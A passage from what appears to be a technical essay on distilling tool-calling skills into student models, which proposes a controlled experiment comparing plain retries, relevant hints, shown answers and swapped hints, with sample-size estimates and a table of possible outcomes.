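- The user gives both zip codes, but `get_zipcode` is still on the list. A student that looks them up anyway is following the list or the topic.
- The list contains 20 further tools that have nothing to do with travel. The calls should stay the same.
- A hint from training appears in front of a request that needs no lookup. It should have no effect.

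SEAL's training records give some reason for concern, because the student was learning to act correctly without learning when no tool call was needed. In the separate run mentioned above, the share of successful attempts rose from 25.1% to 54.1% and the total number of errors fell by 36%, but the number of needless tool calls didn't fall (1,229 in the first sixth of training and 1,254 in the last).

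Yang and colleagues removed the effect by having a small model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. The cue then changed the search rate by 0.3 points or less, and accuracy didn't fall. For function calling, the judge would need careful instructions. If it marked a zip code lookup as unnecessary because a competent model should be able to recall a town's zip code, the penalty would discourage the lookup and reward guessing.

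### An experiment that would decide it

No published experiment compares students that differ only in the kind of help their reasoner received. Such an experiment would need four training sets, all made with the same reasoner, requests, checker and attempt limit:

| Training set | What the reasoner gets after a wrong call |
|---|---|
| Plain retries | The original prompt again |
| Safe hints | A hint based only on the request, the schemas and the tools' outputs |
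| Shown answers | The recorded call |
| Swapped hints | A safe hint written for another request |

The swapped hints serve the same purpose as the swapped references in self-distillation. They control for the effects of a hint that don't depend on its relevance, such as lengthening the prompt and showing that the call was wrong. Some swapped hints will fit the new request by chance, because advice like "check the required arguments" applies to many requests. The researchers should count how often this happens.

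Each student would start from the same model and train on the same number of traces of similar length. The four training sets could still overlap too much for a useful comparison, because the reasoner gets many calls right at the first attempt and those examples would be the same in every set. If only a third of the calls needed a correction, the students would share two thirds of their data, and any difference between them would shrink. The researchers should therefore fix a high share of corrected calls, such as 80%, and use the same share in every set.

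Second, plain retries mostly rescue the easier requests, while shown answers rescue nearly all requests, so the experiment needs to run twice. In the first version, every set covers the same requests, those the reasoner solved under all four conditions, to compare the quality of the reasoning. In the second, each set draws on the requests that its own kind of help rescued, so the comparison also includes the benefit of harder examples.

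SFT should come first because it makes the student copy the reasoning. If the students learned by RL from only the requests and recorded calls, all four sets in the first version of the experiment would be identical, so there would be nothing to compare. The second version would still show whether the rescued requests are worth having.

The test should use tools whose names, argument names and output names don't appear in the training data. The tool lists should include irrelevant tools, and some requests should need no call at all. Scoring should accept any valid order of calls and record first attempts and recoveries separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two students that each succeed about half the time, at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

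$$n\approx\frac{2\times2.8^2\times0.5\times0.5}{d^2}$$

tasks. That is about 390 tasks for a difference of 10 points, 1,570 for 5 points and 4,360 for 3 points. A test the size of SEAL's can therefore reliably detect only differences of about 10 points. Giving every student the same tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat, but each condition would also need at least three training runs.

| Result on unseen tools | What it would mean |
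|---|---|
| Safe hints beat both plain retries and swapped hints on the same requests | Relevant hints lead to reasoning that teaches the student more |
| Safe hints and swapped hints do equally well, and both beat plain retries | The reasoner benefits from a second look at its error, whatever the hint contains |
| Safe hints win only when each set has its own requests | The hints are useful because they rescue hard examples |
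| Shown answers do worse than plain retries on the same requests | The answer-shown penalty extends to function calls, so leaks in hints do real harm |
| Shown answers do as well as safe hints in both versions | Leaks do little harm here, and developers can stop paying for careful hints |
| Safe hints win on familiar tools but not on unseen ones | The student learned the training environment |

Several of these results could occur together. Judging from the experiments on maths and code, shown answers will most likely do worst on the same requests, and safe hints will gain most of their advantage from the hard requests they help solve. But those experiments involved no tools, and a function call has short, checkable parts that could make leaked answers less damaging. If all four students ended up within a few points of each other, the best kind of help would be the one that produced the most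 usable traces per unit of compute.
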